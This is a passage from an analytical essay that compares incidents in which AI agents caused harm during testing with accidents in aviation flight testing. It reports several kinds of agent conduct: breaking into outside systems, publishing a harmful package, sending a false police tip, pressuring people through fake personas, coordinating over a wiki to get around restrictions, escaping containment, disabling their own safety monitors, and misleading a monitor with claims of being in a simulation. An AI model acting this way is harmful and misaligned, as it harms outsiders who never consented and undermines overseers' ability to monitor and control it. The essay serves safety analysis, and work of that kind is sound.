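Anthropic's second incident is a real example of harm spreading through software, like the invented file permissions flaw. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library in what it described as an exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent then entered more of that company's systems. Anthropic notes that Claude hadn't known the company existed when it published the package. Nobody could have asked the victims for consent, because neither the agent nor its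 developer knew who they would be.

The third company fared better because the agent recognized that its target was real and stopped. A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

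In AISI's tests, seven AI models attempted a security challenge 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent).

Those percentages are less reliable than they look because the nine runs were not independent failures. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI attributes most of the activity to one sustained effort by one agent. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but the most serious attempt failed only because a person was suspicious, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

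Two of the people affected had to deal with the agents personally. Several fake personas pressured the software maintainer. The administrator of a small German-language programming wiki kept deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had posted to exchange messages, and the agents kept posting more, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). This harm was minor, but it took up the time of someone who hadn't agreed to any of it.

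In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it submitted a tip to the police's unsolved murders site, saying it might have seen someone matching a description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip never reached investigators, but it could have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person if it had. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that a Claude model also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped.

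### Cases missing from the list

This list, like the list of crashes, is incomplete, but for different reasons. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Most of them are not in the table. For some, the activity may have been no more than a few odd requests to a website.

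The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents as of October 30, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

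Anthropic found a false tip 72 days after Claude had sent it and told the Philadelphia police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report hadn't noticed anything until the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

Some apparent cases have uncertain origins. The research group Transluce reported failed attempts to break into Library and Archives Canada's website in May and June. It thought the attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute them to those agents. The Associated Press also describes contacts with several US government websites, but OpenAI's agents only read public information in some of them, so counting every contact as an attack would overstate the number of attacks.

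Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which draws on a November article by BleepingComputer, on October 20 about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the real test. Epoch gave the agents a way to contact its staff, and they sent 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

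When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Recognising the copy didn't make them behave better. They seem to have returned because only the real site could contain what they were looking for.

### Training, evaluation and ordinary use

Nearly all the serious cases happened during security evaluations, an unusual setting in which the developer asks an agent to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, that developers run them many thousands of times, and that evaluators use models with some safeguards reduced. The six runs in Anthropic's July report came from a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate would be a poor estimate for an agent answering customers' questions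 or repairing a website.

But the behaviour at OpenAI had begun in training, before the security tests. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another in a service meant for installing software, and found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI found that the most severe kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one training run. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased, and that training had then rewarded them.

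There is less evidence from ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. In October, however, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened the monitoring meant to detect misconduct, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The known harm was within OpenAI's own code, and the company had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

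That disclosure matters more for staged autonomy than its small effects suggest. Security tests are a special activity that a developer can stop, as Anthropic did on July 23, but coding jobs make up the middle stages of autonomy. A developer also relies on monitoring to decide whether an agent has behaved well enough to move up, so an agent that weakens monitoring affects the evidence for that decision, whether it meant to or not.

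### Comparing the two records

Every accident in the flight table killed at least four people, while no deaths were reported in any of the AI cases. The worst known effects of the AI cases were stolen credentials, exposed data and cleanup work. Flight testing has a far worse record by severity, and a family in Pacoima would have had good reason to object to anyone calling its risks contained.

The two lists also have very different thresholds for inclusion and cover different periods, so comparing the number of cases would be pointless. The AI list includes a false tip that went straight to spam and still made international news. A list of test flights with the same threshold would include every broken window and frightened horse, and so many more outsiders. The flight record covers most of a century, while the AI record covers about a year in which developers were looking hard for incidents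 because of what had happened at Hugging Face.

We can compare who was harmed when the same sort of thing went wrong in both kinds of test. OpenAI had a warning much like Gulfstream's in late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations, and by July 8 agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

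Gulfstream and OpenAI both continued testing after results that should have stopped them. The harm at Roswell was far worse, but the four people who died there worked for Gulfstream. Much of the harm from OpenAI's tests fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether they resumed.

Configuration errors have also caused harm in both fields. Missing data in the A400M's engine software killed people aboard the aircraft. A misconfigured network in Anthropic's tests let agents into other companies' systems, and the people running the tests didn't notice for months. The victims were not at fault in either case, but the A400M's crew had chosen a job that involved flying untried aircraft.

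AI tests have so far plainly been less harmful than test flights, but when they go wrong, the people affected are often outsiders. The worst test-flight accidents also had outsiders among their victims, but usually because an aircraft happened to come down where they were, whereas the AI agents reached outsiders because those people had something useful for the task.

### The reply that these were security lapses

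Some critics of the industry think these incidents show more about careless companies than about AI. If they are right, developers can keep the aviation model but need better test ranges, meaning isolated networks where an agent can attack only practice targets. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents going rogue can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

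A lot of evidence supports her. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, when it did, and didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test networks had been isolated as intended. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It admits that it had judged this acceptable for earlier AI models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. A flight test team would recognise that mistake, which is like clearing a new aircraft to fly based on the old one's tests.

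The incidents are also less independent than they look. Irregular, a security testing company, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems. OpenAI says Irregular told it in July about an incident involving its models and a similar misconfiguration. Irregular said Meta's case involved the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Because some of the incidents involved the same supplier, the intrusions reported by four developers are weaker evidence that all their agents share a dangerous tendency.

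Impossible tasks contributed as well. OpenAI's security test had 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A developer could remove many of those tasks or give agents an accepted way to stop. AISI likewise found that faulty instructions had convinced some agents that no permitted solution existed. But other agents acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

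In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it partway through its incident. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly affected what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

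In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model was the one that stopped once it identified its target as real. But when researchers re-ran that model from earlier points in the incident, it continued the attack most of the time. The single good outcome had made the model look safer than it was, which is a reason to repeat even the tests that go well in a staged programme.

However, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better instructions would help with some models. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before acting, both newer models correctly said they were in a simulation, so it is unclear what they would have done with a real target.

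OpenAI's full report on the Hugging Face attack describes it from the start as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. This case is also the hardest to attribute to missing safeguards, because OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, and they found and used several unknown flaws to get out. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that developers stand to gain billions from agents that stay within their instructions but still can't produce them reliably.

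Both explanations can be true of the same incident, because it usually takes two failures to harm an outsider:

chance of harm per run = chance that a way out exists × chance that the agent uses it harmfully

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test run in 100 has a way out of the range, and that an agent uses it harmfully one time in ten. A developer that does 100,000 runs should expect 100 incidents. If better ranges reduced the share of runs with a way out to one in 1,000, it should expect ten. That improvement would be well worth making, and it is probably quicker to achieve than making agents ten times less likely to use a way out harmfully.

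The formula treats the first number as a property of the range, which is roughly right for the misconfigured networks. This is less accurate for OpenAI, where whether a way out existed depended on how good the agents were at finding one, so a range that contains one agent may not contain a more capable successor. An aircraft can leave its test area through error or failure, but making it faster doesn't make it better at finding gaps in the boundary.

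Incidents caused by lapses also belong in the comparison. Gulfstream's failure to investigate the earlier rolls and the installation error on the A400M were both lapses. Aviation's safety record consists largely of lapses, and its methods are designed to account for them. It is more useful to compare the consequences of lapses, which in the AI cases often harmed outsiders.

Making test ranges safer would conflict to some extent with making tests realistic. If practice targets look exactly like real companies, an agent that strays onto the internet is less likely to notice that it has left the exercise. Anthropic made this point in its first report, and it partly excuses the agents. Developers who follow the advice to build more lifelike tests will therefore need stronger containment. AISI is adding finer controls on network access and monitors that can block an action as it happens, while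 trying to keep its tests realistic.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But a different monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it was also misled by the agent's repeated claims to be in a simulation. Flight test engineers don't have this problem, because a wing can't give them a false explanation for a warning.

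For evaluations, the reply is mostly right. Isolated networks, solvable tasks and live monitoring would have prevented most of the cases in the table, and test flights were also moved in response to Pacoima. The reply is weaker for the higher steps of the ladder, where the agent works outside any test range, changing code that other people use or working with open internet access. An aircraft also leaves its test range eventually, but by then its behavior inside the range is good evidence of how it will fly outside.
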